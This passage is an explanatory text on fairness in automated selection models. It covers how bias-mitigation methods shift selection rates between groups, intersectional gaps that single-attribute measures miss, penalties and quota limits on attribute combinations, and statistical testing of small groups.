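Transfers are the usual result with data in tables, such as records of applicants or borrowers. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks with one protected attribute, 256 tests in all. The selection rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 164 tests and fell in 8. The rate of the advantaged group fell in 133 and rose in 19. Under reweighting, for example, the average rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% for the advantaged group and rose from 34.8% to 38.5% for the disadvantaged group. In tests where the gap closed more, the disadvantaged group tended to gain more and the advantaged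 group tended to lose more.

Earlier studies found leveling down in image and text models. One proposed explanation is that large models can satisfy a fairness requirement almost perfectly on their training data but fail to generalize, which hurts every group. In the tests on tabular data, the models made errors on 9% of the training data, and the gains and losses on the training data resembled those on new data.

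The study calls this pattern "zero-sum", although the gains and losses did not cancel exactly. When an employer has a fixed number of interviews, selection rates are zero-sum because every extra interview for a woman is one fewer for a man. True positive rates don't have to be zero-sum, because a model that gets better at recognizing suitable people can select more of them from both groups in place of unsuitable ones.

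A higher selection rate isn't always a benefit, either. The share of unsuitable people whom the model selected also rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 156 of the 256 tests. The study treats this as an advantage for the group, which is reasonable for an interview but much less so for a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

With two protected attributes, the gains and losses depend on the combination. The researchers ranked four intersectional groups by how often their members had the favorable outcome in the training data and ran 84 tests.

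| Group's original position | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Lowest | 57 | 4 |

The worst-off group usually gained, but the effect on people disadvantaged on one attribute and advantaged on the other, such as white women, was unpredictable. An employer therefore cannot assume that a penalty on the sex gap helps white women.

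Chen, Li and colleagues also tried leveling up, applying MirrorFair, one of the eight methods, only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, this left the disadvantaged group equally well off and the advantaged group better off. Overall accuracy was similar, but the remaining gaps were often larger. The selection rate also rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, so an employer with 1,000 applicants would have to interview ten more people. For sex or race in the US, using a different decision rule for each group would carry much the same legal risk as separate thresholds.

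### Gaps that attribute weights cannot detect

The earlier example of gaps that cancel out across sex and age also works for sex and race. Suppose four groups have equal numbers of applicants and these selection rates.

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both gaps are zero, whatever their weights, even though a Black man's chance of selection is 20 points lower than a white man's. Lee and colleagues call this problem "fairness gerrymandering", an established term based on an analogy with electoral districts drawn to hide a group's votes.

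With four groups of equal size, a third gap captures what the other two miss. The sex gap is the average of the difference between men and women among white applicants (+20 points) and among Black applicants (−20 points). The third gap, called the interaction, is half the difference between those two figures:

interaction = ½ × (20 − (−20)) = 20 points

An employer can add this gap to the penalty and give it its own weight. With three attributes that each have two groups, there are seven such gaps: three for single attributes, three for pairs and one for all three together.

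Training can create this pattern as well as fail to remove it. Suppose a model starts by selecting 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women, so the sex and race gaps are both 10 points. Selecting 50% of every group would close both gaps. The rates in the table would also close them, but by raising Black women to 60% and lowering white women and Black men to 40%. A penalty on the two gaps is the same for both solutions, so training will favor whichever predicts better.

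Such exact cancellation is probably rare in real data. Xiao and colleagues corrected for two attributes one after the other, without considering their combinations, and the largest selection-rate gap between intersectional groups fell by half on average. In Chen and colleagues' older comparison, the prejudice remover reduced the gaps between these groups in 75% of cases when it handled both attributes, reweighting in 90%, and reject option classification in only 7%. Correcting for each attribute often helps intersectional groups, but the employer has to check whether it did.

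### Penalties on intersectional groups

The most direct solution is to treat each combination of attributes as a group. If white men, white women, Black men and Black women all have the same selection rate, the sex and race gaps must be zero. If their rates differ, neither gap can exceed the difference between the highest and lowest of the four rates, because the rate for each sex or race is an average of the rates for two of these groups.

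The employer can therefore add a term for that largest gap to its weighted sum. The attribute weights still set how much each attribute's gap matters, and the new term's weight sets how much the combinations matter. If the employer replaced the weighted sum with the new term, it would protect every combination but could no longer give race more weight than age.

Lee and colleagues considered a weighted sum with a separate weight for each attribute and rejected it, because it ignores combinations and its weights are hard to set. Their alternative measures whether scores depend on all the protected attributes taken together. It works in three steps:

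1. For every pair of applicants, calculate how far apart their scores are.
2. Calculate how far apart the same two people are on the combined list of attributes.
3. Measure whether pairs who differ more in their attributes also tend to differ more in their scores.

In theory, the result is zero only if scores are unrelated to every combination of attributes. The method can use age in years without dividing it into groups. However, it takes a lot of computation because 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs, and doubling the number of applicants quadruples the work.

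As with FairKM, the designer has to put the attributes on a common scale first, or age in years will outweigh sex. The designer can then make sex count for more by scaling up its values, which brings a kind of attribute weight back into the method.

Lee and colleagues examined another measure that captures links among the protected attributes, such as the link between race and age. Changing the scores cannot remove some of the resulting terms, so the penalty cannot reach zero, and training is likely to become unstable when λ is large, especially with many attributes.

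Limits can also cover combinations of attributes. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, gives the example of a college that admits 500 students and requires at least 40% to be women and 10% to be Black. The college could meet both limits by admitting 200 white women, 50 Black men, 250 white men and no Black women. Cai solves this by adding "Black Female" as a group with its own limit.

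The method then searches for a scoring formula that meets all the limits, for example by changing the weights on grades and test scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. Every applicant is scored with the same formula, which makes the method attractive to employers as well. But Cai proves that with many protected groups the search can be computationally intractable, even with only two scored qualifications. It remains practical if there are few protected groups and few places to fill. A penalty avoids this difficulty because it does not guarantee that the model meets any limit.

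### Groups too small to check

Each additional attribute divides applicants into smaller groups, whose measured rates vary more by chance. Dividing the 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants in New York City's example by sex and by two age bands would leave about ten people in each group. If the overall selection rate is 48%, a group of ten would have to differ from it by about 31 points before the employer could rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence. A group of 100 would have to differ by about 10 points and a group of 1,000 by about 3.

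Ferrara's thesis recommends replacing a fixed threshold with statistical testing that adapts to group size. Large groups get a standard test, and small groups get a Bayesian method, which expresses uncertainty as a range of probable values. The thesis also identifies a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to show unfairness. An auditor should report such a group as untested, because finding no significant gap is not evidence of equal treatment.

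A fixed threshold can also miss real differences between large groups. If a model selects 48% of 10,000 younger applicants and 40% of 10,000 older ones, the ratio of 0.83 satisfies the four-fifths rule, although a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testing many small groups can instead flag differences that are due to chance. If an employer tested all 28 intersectional groups of sex, race and age at the 5% level, a fair model would fail one or two tests on average.

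Including tiny groups in the penalty is riskier than testing them. If the training data contain ten older Native American women and the model selects three, selecting two more would raise their selection rate to 50%. Training might do this by giving weight to something those two happen to share, such as a degree from a particular college. The gap would disappear from the training data without any benefit to the next older Native American woman who applies.

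The employer can include only groups above a minimum size in the penalty, and publish the numbers for the others without drawing conclusions from them. Combining several years of applications makes more groups measurable if the model has not changed much. Merging different groups into an "other" category also increases the numbers, but it can hide opposite gaps, as the sex and race totals did. For a group of ten, it is more useful to read the individual applications and test whether a career break or another stand-in for a protected attribute lowered anyone's score.
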